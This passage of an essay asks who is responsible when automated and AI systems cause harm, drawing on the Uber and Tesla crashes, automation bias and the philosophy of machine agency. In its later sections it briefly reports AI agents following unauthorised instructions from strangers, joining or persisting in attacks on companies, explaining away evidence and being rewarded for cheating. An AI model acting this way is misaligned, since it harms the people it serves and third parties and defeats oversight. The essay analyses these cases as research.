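The car's software detected Herzberg 5.6 seconds before the impact. It classified her at different times as a vehicle, an unknown object and a cyclist, and never predicted her path. Uber had designed it not to brake in an emergency if braking could make a crash less severe but not prevent it, and relied on the driver to step in. Uber had also switched off Volvo's built-in emergency braking because the two systems' radars could interfere with each other. Volvo later simulated 20 versions of Herzberg's movements, and its system avoided her in 17 and slowed the car to below 10 mph in the other three.

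About five months before the crash, Uber cut the number of people in each test car from two to one so that it could run more cars. Cameras filmed the drivers, but supervisors rarely watched the recordings. Even so, in less than a year they had caught 18 drivers breaking the ban on phones. Uber's self-driving division had no safety department, and its head of operations was also its safety manager, despite having no experience of safety management.

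The NTSB named Vasquez's distraction as the probable cause. It found that Uber had contributed through poor risk assessment, weak oversight of drivers and a failure to deal with "automation complacency", the tendency to stop paying proper attention to a machine that usually works. It also listed Arizona's lax supervision of testing and Herzberg's decision to cross outside a crosswalk as contributing factors. The NTSB investigates causes and does not assign blame, so its ranking does not mean that Vasquez was more blameworthy than Uber's managers.

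In March 2019 a county attorney found "no basis for criminal liability" for Uber, Fortune (2019) reported. Uber had already settled with Herzberg's family. Prosecutors charged Vasquez, the backup driver, with negligent homicide in September 2020. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in July 2023 and received three years of supervised probation, according to NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023).

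*Navigating Autonomous Vehicles Levels*, in the Arizona State Law Journal, asks whether it is reasonable to expect anyone to respond instantly in such a situation. The NTSB's estimate of two to four seconds suggests that a person who was watching could have responded, though it is less certain that a person can keep watching. Vasquez had already completed the same loop 73 times with the car driving itself, and if her attention had simply drifted, she would have had a fairly good excuse. But she chose to start a television show, and she could foresee the danger as easily as Dan could when he drank before driving.

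Vasquez deserved some blame, so Elish's term fits her only in part. But it seems unfair that she alone faced criminal charges, when Uber's managers had removed her colleague, neglected the recordings and knew that other drivers used their phones. Her blame does not reduce theirs. Uber could have kept a second person in each car all along. It put one back after the crash and installed cameras that sound an alert when the driver looks away for several seconds.

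### The verdict against Tesla

In August 2025 a Miami jury held both the driver and Tesla responsible for a fatal crash. George McGee was driving a Tesla through Key Largo, Florida, in April 2019 with Autopilot, the company's driver-assistance system, switched on. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it, and the car went through an intersection at about 62 mph (Insurance Journal, 2026). The car killed Naibel Benavides, 22, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo. Tesla argued that McGee was solely at fault because he had his foot on the accelerator, which overrode Autopilot's control of the speed.

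The jury put 67% of the fault on McGee and 33% on Tesla. According to Electrek (2026), it set compensation at $129 million, including about $43 million from Tesla, and ordered Tesla to pay a further $200 million in punitive damages. Fortune (2025) reported that Tesla had refused to settle for $60 million.

The jury's percentages divide the cost of the harm rather than the blame for it. Punitive damages are closer to a measure of blame because they are meant to punish. The jury could consistently think that McGee contributed more to the crash and that Tesla's conduct still deserved punishment.

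Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict in February 2026, and Tesla appealed to the Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026) and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce (2026) both filed briefs supporting Tesla on 9 July. The Chamber objects to the size of the punitive award and to any duty to fit safety features that are not standard in the industry. Its 9 July update lists the appeal as pending, so the award is not yet final.

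McGee was both the user of the system and its only supervisor. Elish quotes Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, warning in 2015 that using the company's self-steering software was "not a case of abdicating responsibility". A warning like this gives drivers a duty to pay attention, and McGee failed in that duty. But the warning protects the company only if its other statements and its products do not encourage drivers to relax. Musk's other statements about Autopilot came up at the trial, and Tesla complained afterwards that they had misled the jury.

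### Why watching is hard

The Portuguese, Spanish and Italian ethics bodies warned about excessive reliance on automated advice, which psychologists call "automation bias". In an experiment published in *Radiology* in 2023, Thomas Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to classify mammograms with suggestions they were told came from an AI system. The least experienced radiologists chose the correct category about 80% of the time when the suggestion was right and about 20% of the time when it was wrong. Very experienced radiologists fell from 82% to 46%.

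Training in how to use AI does not seem to solve the problem. In 2025 Ihsan Ayyub Qazi and colleagues ran a trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had taken a 20-hour course on AI. Doctors who received sound advice from a language model scored about 85% for their diagnostic reasoning, while those whose advice contained deliberate errors in half of the cases scored about 73%.

Supervision can get worse as machines get better, because people are less likely to notice a failure in a system that rarely fails, according to research cited by the NTSB. If the hospital replaced its agent with one that made a tenth as many mistakes, the nurse would probably catch a smaller share of them. Patients might still be much safer, but it would be less reasonable to blame her for the mistakes she missed.

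The person supervising may also have too little time to react. Uber's software detected the imminent collision only 1.2 seconds before impact. Google's self-driving project stopped designing cars that do nearly all the driving but return control to a person for the hardest moments, because it concluded that it could not reasonably solve this "handoff problem".

### More approvals than anyone can check

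The nurse's main difficulty was volume, and software companies have a similar problem because AI agents now write changes to programs faster than people can read them. Typically, automated tests run on each change and then a person approves it. Romanchuk and Bondar (2026), in *The Responsibility Vacuum*, compare the rate at which agents produce decisions, *G*, with the rate at which a person can properly check them, *H*. As long as *G* is no higher than *H*, the reviewer can understand what she approves. When *G* is far above *H*, she has to rely on signals such as a green tick from the tests, and approval becomes a ritual. Romanchuk and Bondar call this a responsibility vacuum, in which a decision takes effect but nobody has both the authority to approve it and the capacity to understand it.

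Suppose the hospital's agent makes 300 changes in a ten-hour night, so *G* is 30 an hour. If the nurse does nothing else and needs three minutes to compare each change with the patient's record, *H* is 20 an hour. Checking all 300 changes would take her 15 hours.

Romanchuk and Bondar argue that adding more automated tests makes the problem worse, because a reviewer with no extra time will look at the test results instead of the work. They also think that proper checking collapses at a threshold rather than declining gradually. They offer no measurements for either claim, and the second is doubtful, because a nurse with too many changes to review could skip the patients who moved one place and look carefully at a man who dropped eight, if her screen showed how far each patient had moved.

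The definition also applies to one decision at a time. Perhaps nobody at the hospital had both authority over the man's place in the queue and the capacity to understand it. But the managers who set her workload could have done the same arithmetic, so the vacuum around that one change does not excuse them.

Romanchuk and Bondar see three ways to avoid the vacuum. An organisation can slow its agents down, make someone responsible for whole batches of decisions or for the system, or let the system act without individual approvals and accept liability for the results. All three have drawbacks, and Romanchuk and Bondar think organisations end up in the vacuum because they avoid choosing. The second option looks best for the hospital. One senior doctor could realistically review a sample of the agent's changes every week and answer for how often it ranks patients too low.

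### Answering for a decision someone else made

Some workers cannot reject an AI system's decisions. Lee, Lee and Mutlu (2026), in *From Tool to Agent*, interviewed 16 people in the United States who use AI at work. The six doctors among them kept the final say, but the five bank workers did not. An automated system approved or refused loans, and the bank workers had to explain its decisions to customers. "They're not asking the system why they were denied; they're asking me," one of them said. Two branch managers thought the system had misjudged customers whose bankruptcies followed medical or insurance problems or natural disasters, but they had little means of correcting it.

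The other five worked in jobs where AI directed the work or set the default. A recruiting director could reject the system's recommendation but had to justify doing so to colleagues, and did not have to justify accepting it. The nurse may have been in the same position, and if she had to explain every rejection but no approvals, her power to reject was weaker than it appeared.

Sixteen interviews cannot show how common these arrangements are. But the bank workers were in a worse position than a hospital director who has to account for a death that was nobody's fault, because their employers had not given them the information they needed to explain anything.

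In September 2026 a panel convened by MIT Sloan Management Review and the consulting firm BCG advised organisations to name an accountable human for every decision. A person who knows she will have to answer for a decision has a reason to ask questions beforehand, and anyone it harms knows whom to approach. Naming someone also counters the problem of many hands.

But naming a responsible person does not give that person control. The hospital already had a name for every change to the queue, since the nurse had approved each one, and this gave her neither more time nor a better screen. Putting her name on 300 decisions a night would make her a clear case of a moral crumple zone. The advice is much better if the named person can reduce the number of decisions, demand reasons for them or switch the agent off.

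### Setting a goal and leaving the means to the machine

In "Responsibility for Killer Robots" (2019), Johannes Himmelreich argues that a commander controls the risk of harm from an autonomous weapon because she decides whether to use it. He compares this to commanders' control over what their soldiers do, for which people already hold commanders responsible. His argument suggests that a user who gives an AI system a goal also has control, even though she may not see any of the steps it takes.

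Sven Nyholm reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument in "Attributing Agency to Automated Systems" (2018). He accepts that a self-driving car or an autonomous weapon acts in a limited sense, but argues that it does so in collaboration with people, who set its goals and can stop it, much like the senior partners in a collaboration between humans. He suggests determining who is responsible by asking who supervises the machine, who can take over from it, and who monitors and updates it. By these criteria, responsibility falls largely on the driver when a Tesla is in Autopilot mode, but on the company when it monitors and updates the car and the people inside are only passengers.

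Suppose a bed manager in the hospital case had told the agent to reduce the average waiting time. One effective way to do that is to treat quick cases first and leave complicated ones, such as the man's unexplained stomach pain, until later. Nobody knows whether this is why the agent moved him. On Himmelreich's account, the bed manager still had control, because the agent would not have been working towards that goal without her instruction.

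However, the nurse had control in this sense too, because the man would have kept his place if she had pressed "reject". So did the developer, which could have declined to sell the agent. Himmelreich's argument is a good answer to the claim that nobody had any control, but it doesn't settle which of these people is to blame. That depends much more on what each of them could have known. The bed manager could have foreseen that a goal about averages would be bad for some patients, and she had days to think about it, while the nurse had a few seconds.

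Nyholm's questions separate them better. The agent served the hospital's goals, the managers could switch it off, and the developer presumably updated it, so most of the responsibility would go to the managers and some to the developer. The nurse was officially the supervisor, but she could not monitor the agent in any useful way. One weakness in the comparison with human partners is that a senior partner can usually ask a junior one what he is planning and why, and the junior partner can refuse an instruction. Someone who tells a taxi driver to hurry can expect him not to drive along the pavement, and the driver is to blame if he does. If an agent cannot share blame in this way, its user has to think harder about the ways it could carry out her instructions.

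### The owner and the stranger

Sometimes the person instructing an AI system has no right to do so. In *Agents of Chaos*, Shapira, Wendler and colleagues (2026) set up six AI agents with their own email accounts and let twenty researchers spend two weeks trying to make them misbehave. Each agent had an owner, who configured it and controlled its permissions, and anyone else who could message it was a "non-owner". Some agents carried out non-owners' instructions without authorisation.

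If a stranger persuades an AI agent to hand over its owner's private files, the stranger is plainly to blame, just as someone who tricks a receptionist into opening a safe would be. The stranger is not to blame if she honestly believed she was allowed to have the files.

The owner may be at fault as well. Shapira and colleagues did not restrict which tools their agents could use, which was reasonable in an isolated experiment meant to discover what would go wrong. An owner who gave an agent similar freedom over a company's real records, and let outsiders write to it, would be taking a risk that is now public knowledge. The stranger's wrongdoing would not excuse her, because she should have guarded against such wrongdoing. But if she had restricted the agent sensibly and the stranger had found a flaw that nobody knew about, she would have a good excuse.

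### When it is fair to hold them responsible

It is fair to blame a supervisor or user for failing to prevent a harm only if she had a real opportunity to prevent it. She needs enough time to judge what the system is doing, and information relevant to that judgment. One radiologist told Lee and colleagues that a warning when the quality of a scan might limit the software's performance would help him more than a general statement that the software is 95% accurate.

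A supervisor needs authority to stop the system and protection from punishment for false alarms. She also needs training, including regular practice at the task the machine normally performs. The two junior pilots of Flight 447 had spent most of their flying hours in highly automated Airbuses, and Elish cites research showing that manual skills fade when automation takes over.

Vasquez largely met these conditions. She could see the road and brake at any time, and her three weeks of training had included practice with dummy pedestrians. So it is fair to blame her, even though Uber had made her job harder than necessary. The bank workers had almost no authority and little information, so it would be unfair to blame them for a wrong refusal. The nurse had at least formal authority over each change, but neither the time nor the information to use it well.

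That does not automatically clear her. A supervisor who realises that she cannot do her job usually has a duty to tell someone. If the nurse had known for months that she was approving changes blindly and had said nothing, she would share the blame for the arrangement, though less than the managers who designed it. If she had complained and the managers had told her to keep approving changes, it would be very hard to blame her for the man's death.

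## Can the AI system itself be responsible?

Suppose the inquiry in the hospital case clears the nurse, the managers and the engineers. That leaves the AI agent, which did move the man down the queue. Most people would find it absurd to blame a program, but some of the reasons they might give would also excuse humans whom almost everyone holds responsible.

### Only persons have moral autonomy

The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies (EGE) held that AI systems cannot be morally responsible because only human beings have moral autonomy, the capacity to choose one's own rules and goals.

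Newborn babies and people with severe dementia lack this capacity, and nobody blames them for the harm they do, so the test is correct in these cases. But if babies fail the test because they lack the capacity, a machine should fail only if it lacks the capacity too, and someone has to find out whether it does. If responsibility depends instead on being human, the test no longer explains why babies are exempt, since babies are human.

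The EGE's standard is also very demanding. A man who took all his moral rules from his parents and never questioned them has not chosen them in any strong sense. But he is still to blame if he robs a neighbour, because he understands that robbery is wrong and could have acted on that understanding. A machine might meet this lower standard, of understanding that an act is wrong and being able to act on that understanding, without meeting the EGE's.

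### Punishing a machine

Sparrow ruled out holding the machine responsible because it cannot suffer and so cannot be punished. He saw little point in building a weapon that could suffer, since it would deserve as much protection as the soldiers it replaced.

A brain injury could leave a woman unable to feel pain, distress or regret but still able to explain why murder is wrong. If she poisoned a colleague for money, prison would not make her suffer, but many people would still think her guilty. Courts also punish companies, which cannot suffer either. Some philosophers would excuse the woman because they think nobody fully understands what is wrong with hurting people without knowing what it is like to be hurt. That is a better argument than Sparrow's, but it concerns moral understanding rather than punishment.

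Punishment may have uses that do not depend on suffering. The Gradient's *Reasons to Punish Autonomous Robots* describes human guilt as partly a way of correcting errors, because guilt makes us respond to criticism by revising how we see the situations in which we chose badly. The essay argues that robots will need a machine version of guilt to be useful around people.

The hospital's developer could correct the error by retraining the agent to stop ranking such patients too low, but engineers also repair a faulty lift without thinking it guilty. Retraining would be more like punishment if the agent changed because it understood the criticism.

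It is also unclear whom the developer would be punishing. Suppose the same model runs in forty hospitals, and the copy that moved the man kept no memory of that night. Retraining the model would change that copy and thirty-nine others that had nothing to do with his death.

### Values that someone else installed

In *Robots, Autonomy, and Responsibility*, Hakli and Mäkelä assume for the sake of argument that engineers can build robots with consciousness, emotions and the ability to reflect on their own values. They argue that such robots might still not be responsible, because of how the robots acquired their values.

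Hakli and Mäkelä borrow an example from the philosopher Alfred Mele. Ann is a philosopher who works twelve hours a day and loves it. Her colleague Beth is just as talented, but has decided after years of reflection that other things matter more to her. Their dean wants Beth to be like Ann, so he has her secretly brainwashed. Beth now has Ann's values and endorses them when she reflects on them, as Ann does. Mele thinks Ann is autonomous and Beth is not, though their minds now work the same way. Hakli and Mäkelä think a robot is like Beth, because other people engineered its character.

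Hakli and Mäkelä answer the obvious objection that genes and upbringing program humans too by arguing that the kind of influence matters. On Mele's account, a value is not authentically a person's own if she cannot get rid of it and did not cause that inability herself. Hakli and Mäkelä imagine a soldier's son who adopts his tyrannical father's values and kills for money, but later goes through a crisis and becomes a peace activist, so he was able to get rid of the values he grew up with. A robot that learns from rewards can also change a great deal, but it needs some built-in objective to learn anything, and it cannot get rid of that objective.

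This argument would excuse some humans. The philosopher Susan Wolf describes JoJo, the son of a sadistic dictator who raised him to share his values. JoJo grows up to torture people on a whim and sees nothing wrong with it. Wolf thinks he is not responsible, and many people at least hesitate to blame him.

Parental love is a harder case for the argument. Most parents cannot stop caring more about their own children than about strangers' children, and they never chose this. If a mother bribes an examiner to pass her son, she acts on a value she cannot shed, but she is still to blame. Hakli and Mäkelä cannot distinguish her from a robot by saying that no one manipulated her, because they accept that a value can be compelled even if no one installed it. They could say that she was able to weigh her love for her son against honesty. But a robot might also be able to weigh its built-in values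 against one another, and then its history alone would not excuse it.

The argument also needs some adjustment for agents built on language models. Developers use rewards to shape a model during training, but the model does not necessarily pursue those rewards afterwards. A user can sometimes argue the model out of a view, but the change usually does not carry over to the next conversation, whereas the mercenary's change of heart lasted.

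In *Moral Responsibility of Robots and Hybrid Agents* (2019), Hakli and Mäkelä also answer the EGE's question about "shared responsibility" between humans and machines. They argue that if a robot cannot be a moral agent, it cannot bear part of a team's responsibility either. On that view, when a doctor and a program make a diagnosis together, any responsibility for it belongs to people.

### Good and evil without blame

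In *On the Morality of Artificial Agents* (2004), Floridi and Sanders propose separating whether something is a moral agent from whether it is responsible. They imagine two figures, H and W, watched through a camera in a hospital. Both respond to patients, act without being prompted, and change their procedures after seeing what works. H kills a patient and W cures one. One figure is human and the other is software, but an observer who sees only this behaviour cannot tell which is which. Floridi and Sanders conclude that both are moral agents, in the sense that both can be sources of good or evil.

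They admit that it would be ridiculous to scold software. They compare such software to a search-and-rescue dog, which does real good although it thinks it is playing a game. They call such an agent "accountable" for what it does, meaning only that it is the source of the good or harm, not that it owes anybody an explanation.

One advantage of this view is that people can deal with a harmful agent before they know whose fault it is. Floridi and Sanders suggest modifying it, isolating it or deleting it, much as antivirus software treats an infected file. They would judge an agent by whether its behaviour stays within a limit people have set, such as the share of emails a filter may wrongly block. The hospital could set a limit for patients ranked dangerously low and switch the agent off whenever it exceeded that limit. This is sensible, but safety engineers do the same with brakes and boilers,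 and it is not clear what calling the machine a moral agent adds.

*Ethics of Designing Artificial Agents* objects that an agent can look autonomous to its user but not to its designer, who can see the table of rules it follows. The paper holds that an agent that cannot modify this table is not a moral agent, and that its designer is fully responsible for what it does. This is fair if the table is short enough to read. The hospital agent's settings may also have been fixed, but its designer could not have predicted everything it would do from them.

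### The comparison with companies

The most developed argument that machines can be responsible relies on an analogy with companies. In *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence*, List (2021) argues that if a company can be responsible in its own right, apart from its staff, an AI system could be too. Both can represent how things are, have goals, and act to achieve them. Like Sparrow, he compares a system's designers to the parents of adult children.

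List does not infer that machines are responsible just because this would close a responsibility gap. A hurricane can do enormous damage for which nobody is to blame, and that does not make the hurricane responsible. He sets three conditions, adapted from those that Philip Pettit proposed for groups:

- **Moral agency:** it can judge what is right and wrong, and respond appropriately to those judgments.
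- **Knowledge:** it has the information it needs to judge its choices, or reasonable access to it.
- **Control:** it has the control required to choose between its options.

A well-run company can meet the first condition through its procedures, such as an ethics committee whose objections can stop a project. Outsiders can then challenge what the company does and get reasons in reply. Pettit calls such an agent "conversable".

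A critic might say that a company can discuss reasons only because it consists of people who can. List replies that it does not matter how an agent manages to respond to reasons, as long as it does. That seems right in principle, but then the comparison with companies cannot show that any particular machine is responsible, and someone has to check whether that machine meets the conditions. List thought in 2021 that existing systems did not meet them.

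### Do today's agents meet List's conditions?

AI agents have since become much better at moral reasoning, at least in their written answers. In a 2025 study by Danica Dillion and colleagues, Americans rated advice from OpenAI's GPT-4o as slightly more moral, thoughtful and trustworthy than advice from the philosopher who writes the *New York Times* ethics column.

But List's first condition also requires an agent to act on its judgments. The OpenAI agents that refused to join the attack on Hugging Face acted on their judgments, which a dog or a thermostat cannot do, but other agents in the same test took part in it.

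Inconsistency weakens the case that AI systems can be responsible. In 2025 Vanessa Cheung and colleagues gave several language models moral dilemmas and found that most of them leaned towards answering "no", so their advice could change with the wording of the question. Developers have since replaced those models, but the Claude model that stopped its attack on a real company was also inconsistent, since it carried on in most re-runs. Such behaviour is hard to reconcile with the understandable pattern that Fischer and Ravizza require. People are inconsistent too, and being honest one day does not excuse a lie the next, but a person can usually recognise the inconsistency as their own and try to do better.

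To be conversable, an agent must also be able to report its real reasons. In a 2025 experiment at Anthropic, Jack Lindsey planted concepts in models' internal activity and asked whether they noticed anything unusual. The best model, Claude Opus 4.1, detected the concept about 20% of the time. So models may have some access to their own workings, but their fluent explanations are weak evidence of why they acted. This unreliability counts against an agent's responsibility but doesn't rule it out, because people misreport their reasons too.

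Today's agents often meet the knowledge condition. The hospital's agent could read every test result, and faster than the nurse could. Anthropic's models had a partial excuse because they were falsely told they had no internet access, but they explained away evidence, and people who do that lose much of their excuse.

Control is harder to assess. Some agents refused to attack Hugging Face, which suggests that refusing was possible. But a language model usually generates each word partly at random, so a chance difference early on can lead two copies to act differently. If chance explains why one copy attacked and another did not, the refusal of one does not show that the other had control. OpenAI's research model was also rewarded for cheating in training. If those rewards made some copies persist regardless of any reasons to stop, those copies lacked control, as Kevin, the kleptomaniac, did.

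Today's agents therefore meet List's conditions only partly, some better than others. None has been shown to have the stable, self-correcting moral judgment that people expect of an ordinary adult, so it would be premature to treat one as blameworthy. This may not be true of every later system. Gogoshin (2021), in *Robot Responsibility and Moral Community*, notes that the exclusion of robots is "almost a foregone conclusion", and questions that exclusion by looking at how people hold one another responsible in practice.

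List wants regulators to allow autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems are fit to be responsible, or if someone else takes on the responsibility. Da Silva replies in *Autonomous Artificial Intelligence and Liability* that requiring "moral" AI is too demanding, because it is technically difficult to build and there are other ways to check a system's quality. He is probably right about the hospital, where an agent's accuracy in ranking patients would matter more than its ability to discuss ethics.

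### What developers ask of their models

Some developers already tell their models to behave like responsible agents. Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, describes the character the company wants the model to have. It asks Claude to care about the consequences of its actions and to own its mistakes as a mature adult would, without excessive anxiety. It also treats responsibility as something that can shift. If a user lies to Claude to get help with something harmful, for example, part of the responsibility moves to the user.

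The 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, which sets out how the company's models should behave, put more weight on duties. It told models not to break the law or adopt goals of their own, such as avoiding shutdown.

These documents set out how a model should act, but they do not settle whether it can deserve blame. Parents tell a four-year-old to own up to breaking a vase long before they think her fully responsible, partly because children become responsible this way. No one knows whether the same treatment works on a model. Asking a model to own its mistakes also does not relieve the company of responsibility for the company's mistakes, and Anthropic writes in the constitution that it takes full responsibility for its own actions.

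### Legal standing is a different matter

The law can treat something as a person, with rights or duties, whether or not it can be blameworthy. A baby can own a house, and a company can owe damages without anyone there being at fault. Alexander, Simon and Pinard (2025) write in *How Should the Law Treat Future AI Systems?* that every jurisdiction that has ruled on the matter classes AI systems as objects. They expect this classification to become harder to sustain as systems become more human-like, for instance if people want to marry their companion robots or leave them an inheritance.

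In February 2017 the European Parliament voted by 396 to 123, with 85 abstentions, for the resolution *Civil Law Rules on Robotics*. It asked the European Commission to consider a legal status under which, in the long run, the most sophisticated autonomous robots could become "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause". The idea concerned liability, so Parliament could raise it without believing that a robot could deserve blame.

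More than 150 experts in robotics, law and ethics opposed the idea in an open letter to the Commission in April 2018. They thought it overestimated what robots could do and drew too much on science fiction. They also argued that no existing kind of legal person was a suitable model. If robots had the status of human beings, they would acquire human rights, and if they had the status of companies, people would still have to represent and direct them. In October 2020 Parliament itself said that AI systems did not need legal personality.

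The letter's point about companies holds as long as somebody is answerable for the robot. *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2025) considers a case in which nobody is. An AI agent earns enough money to pay for its own servers and keeps running for years after its owner dies. When it then harms someone, there is no one to sue.

One proposal treats personhood as a bundle of rights and duties that a society can separate, giving each kind of system only those that solve a problem. An ownerless agent might be open to sanctions without having a vote, and without anyone deciding whether it is conscious. The proposal is modelled on maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship whose owners are out of reach and sell it to pay for the damage it caused. A court could similarly seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software, provided the agent has a stable identity,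 such as an entry in a register or a cryptographic address.

Alexander and colleagues interpret the law on ships differently. They point out that when the United States brought a case against 422 casks of wine in 1828, nobody held the wine responsible. The procedure gave the court power over property whose owner was absent or unknown. If they are right, a court may be able to seize an ownerless agent's money without making the agent a person. Either way, an agent is harder to arrest than a ship because it can have copies on servers in several countries.

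Leibo and colleagues go further and deny that there is any deeper fact about what makes something a person, morally or legally. Their proposal does not depend on this denial, which is less plausible for blame than for liability. A society can decide that an agent must pay for damage, but deciding that an agent controls its actions does not give it that control.

### Duties without rights

In *Law-Following AI*, O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues propose imposing legal duties directly on AI agents without giving them rights. They argue that the law should require agents in high-stakes settings to obey a broad set of laws, including core parts of criminal and constitutional law, and to refuse illegal orders. Language models can already read and reason about laws as written, so programmers would not have to translate each law into code, which lawyers once assumed would be necessary.

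They worry mainly about governments using AI agents. A human official may refuse an illegal order, but an agent built only to be loyal would not, and the law often shields governments and officials from lawsuits afterwards. They intend the duties to supplement, not replace, the liability of the people behind an agent.

In the hospital, a law-following agent would refuse a manager's order to falsify waiting times. The proposal would have been less help to the man who died, because nobody seems to have ordered anything illegal, and an agent can rank a patient too low while trying to obey every law. Still, the proposal shows that an agent can have legal duties without being a fitting target of blame. If the agent broke one of these duties, an inquiry could record that it had acted unlawfully and still have to ask who built it that way.

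### Does blaming the machine let people off?

Many people resist the idea that machines can be responsible because they expect companies to use it to avoid blame. List shares this concern and thinks nobody should escape the consequences of a risky decision by saying "the algorithm did it".

*Robot Criminals*, an article that defends criminal liability for some robots, replies that convicting a robot would not absolve its manufacturer, trainers or owner. A conviction could also condemn the wrong and bring some relief to victims when no human is sufficiently at fault, and the process might help identify any people who are at fault. The first claim is correct as a point about blame. If an AI agent could be blameworthy, its blame would not reduce its maker's, just as two people who plan a murder together do not reduce each other's blame.

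If the law made an agent liable in place of its owner, a company could assign its riskiest work to an agent that owned almost nothing, just as some businesses use shell companies. Under the proposal for ownerless agents, a developer could similarly avoid liability by releasing an agent anonymously, so that it had no owner to sue. Lawmakers could reduce both dangers by making the agent liable in addition to the people behind it, and by holding anyone who deliberately sets an agent loose responsible for doing so.

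Limited time is another reason for an inquiry to begin with the human decisions. Even if the hospital's AI system turned out to be a full moral agent, the managers would still have given one nurse more changes than she could check.

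## Does responsibility require being able to explain what the system did?

In the hospital case, the managers cannot tell the man's family why the AI agent moved him down the queue. The European Group on Ethics in Science and New Technologies called the actions of learning systems "often no longer intelligible". The group thought it unfortunate that some of the most powerful systems are also the most opaque, meaning that people cannot trace the systems' outputs to understandable reasons or steps.

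Sometimes a system is opaque only because its developer knows how it works and refuses to say, and a court can order the developer to disclose what it knows. Cases are harder when the developer doesn't know either.

Someone who says she can't explain a system may lack one or more of three things. She may not know its mechanism, or how it gets from inputs to outputs. She may not know the reasons for one decision, such as which facts about the man led the agent to move him. Or she may have no grounds for trusting the system in general, such as a record of how often it has been right. One can have any of these without the others. Everyone can see how a lottery machine works, but there is no reason it picked ball 17. A gardener may reliably tell which roses will die without being able to say how he knows.

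The hospital can explain neither how the agent came to act as it did nor the reasons for its action. Whether the managers had grounds for trusting the agent depends on how well they or the developer tested it.

### An answer for the people affected

Coeckelbergh (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence, Responsibility Attribution, and a Relational Justification of Explainability*, assumes that only humans can be responsible, and asks whom they are responsible to. Aristotle noted that a person can be ignorant of the instrument she is using. A judge is in this position if she keeps someone in prison because a program predicts he will reoffend, and she doesn't know how it reached that prediction.

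Coeckelbergh thinks we should also want explanations for the prisoner's sake. Someone affected by a decision can reasonably ask why it was made, and whoever made it with the help of AI should be able to answer, even if the judge's ignorance had done no harm. Buddeberg (2026), in *Shared Responsibility for the Development and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, similarly counts the duty to justify one's conduct with good reasons as one of three dimensions of responsibility.

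A person has to give the explanation, and it can be short. People normally explain something by selecting what the listener wants and needs to know rather than reciting every cause, so a system only has to be transparent enough for someone to give such an explanation. Coeckelbergh suggests asking people in advance what kind of explanation they would want. Where machines decide too fast for anyone to ask, as in some financial trading, he thinks society should consider whether to automate to that degree.

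This is a convincing account of what responsible people owe, but it doesn't imply that people can be blamed only for what they can explain. If the judge cannot say why she kept a man in prison, she is still responsible for keeping him there, and her failure to explain counts further against her. Someone already does wrong when she chooses a tool she can't explain for a decision she knows she will have to explain.

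What would count as an answer is also less clear than it seems. Suppose the hospital's director told the family that the agent makes half as many dangerous mistakes as clerks did, and that this was one of them. That would explain why she used the agent, but not why it moved the man. People sometimes accept such an answer. A family whose child loses a lottery for a school place may think the lottery fair, even though they get no reason why their child lost. But the agent, unlike a lottery, presumably reacted to something in the man's record, and his family may fear that it was his age or his poor English. They need the reason for this decision to know whether someone wronged him in a way that the error rate would not reveal.

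### Approving without the reasons

Baum, Mantel and colleagues (2022) make the stronger claim in *From Responsibility to Reason-Giving Explainable Artificial Intelligence* that a person who approves a system's output often cannot be responsible for the decision unless she knows the system's reasons.

Baum and colleagues give the example of Herbert, a manager who hires staff with the help of a program that recommends which applicants to keep. The program recommends rejecting April, a Black woman, because it is biased against Black women. A trustworthy body has accredited the program, so Herbert has good grounds for thinking it fair, and he follows the recommendation. He knows that he is rejecting April but does not know, and is in no position to know, that he is discriminating against her. Baum and colleagues conclude that he is responsible for rejecting her but not for discriminating against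 her, although the two are the same act. The nurse was in a similar position when she approved the change to the queue.

If the program had shown its reasons, Herbert might have noticed the problem. Even if the program never used April's race directly, it might have listed her university, hobbies and postcode as decisive. Herbert could have recognised that the university was historically Black and the neighbourhood mostly Black, and started to ask questions.

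In a second version of the story, Herbert reads the applications first and puts April in his top three, but the program leaves her out. The program may be biased, or it may have found that people with her combination of qualifications soon leave for better jobs, which would be a good reason to prefer someone else. Herbert cannot tell which, so Baum and colleagues think that choosing between his judgment and the program's would be arbitrary and that he is not directly responsible for the choice. The employer therefore faces a dilemma, because the program is pointless when it agrees with Herbert and undermines the responsibility he was there to bear when it disagrees.

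They concede in a footnote that Herbert could sometimes rely on the program's track record or his own, but add that the two records may be equally good and that it can be hard to say whether past hires were the best available. The concession deserves more than a footnote, because many systems have a measurable record.

The dilemma also leaves out what people can do when they are unsure. Herbert could interview April, which would take him an hour. And the two possible mistakes are rarely equally bad. Suppose the nurse had thought the man should stay in third place and could not tell whether she or the agent was right. If she wrongly left him there, a few other patients would have waited a little longer, but if she wrongly moved him, he might have died. The difference in harm would have given her a good reason to press "reject" even if she knew nothing about the agent's reasons, and it would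 be fair to blame her for ignoring that difference.

So the argument is strongest when the person has no view of her own and no sign that anything is wrong, as was roughly true of the nurse. It is then a reason to excuse her and look instead to the people who decided what her screen would show. Baum and colleagues allow that others may be indirectly responsible if they failed to give the approver what she needed. They also accept that a responsibility gap may be worth tolerating when there is no time for an explanation, for example in a self-driving car that is much safer than human drivers.

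### Treatments that work for unknown reasons

Medicine provides the best reply to both arguments. Doctors prescribed aspirin for pain for decades before anyone knew how it worked. They have also long prescribed lithium to stabilise patients' moods, though its mechanism is still uncertain. Few people think these doctors acted irresponsibly, because there was good evidence that the drugs helped.

Explanations can also do harm when they are convincing and false. Surgeons long preferred to remove as much tissue as possible from women with breast cancer because they thought this would make the cancer less likely to return, but clinical trials eventually showed that they were wrong. In another trial, people at high risk of lung cancer took large doses of beta-carotene, which many had expected to protect them, and more of them got cancer than in the comparison group. Experienced doctors also often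 make judgements that even they can't explain. Some therefore argue that patients most need proof that a system works for its task, and some critics have called the preference for interpretable systems a "lethal prejudice" because it may reduce accuracy. *The virtues of interpretable medical AI* (Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard, 2022) defends interpretability against this charge.

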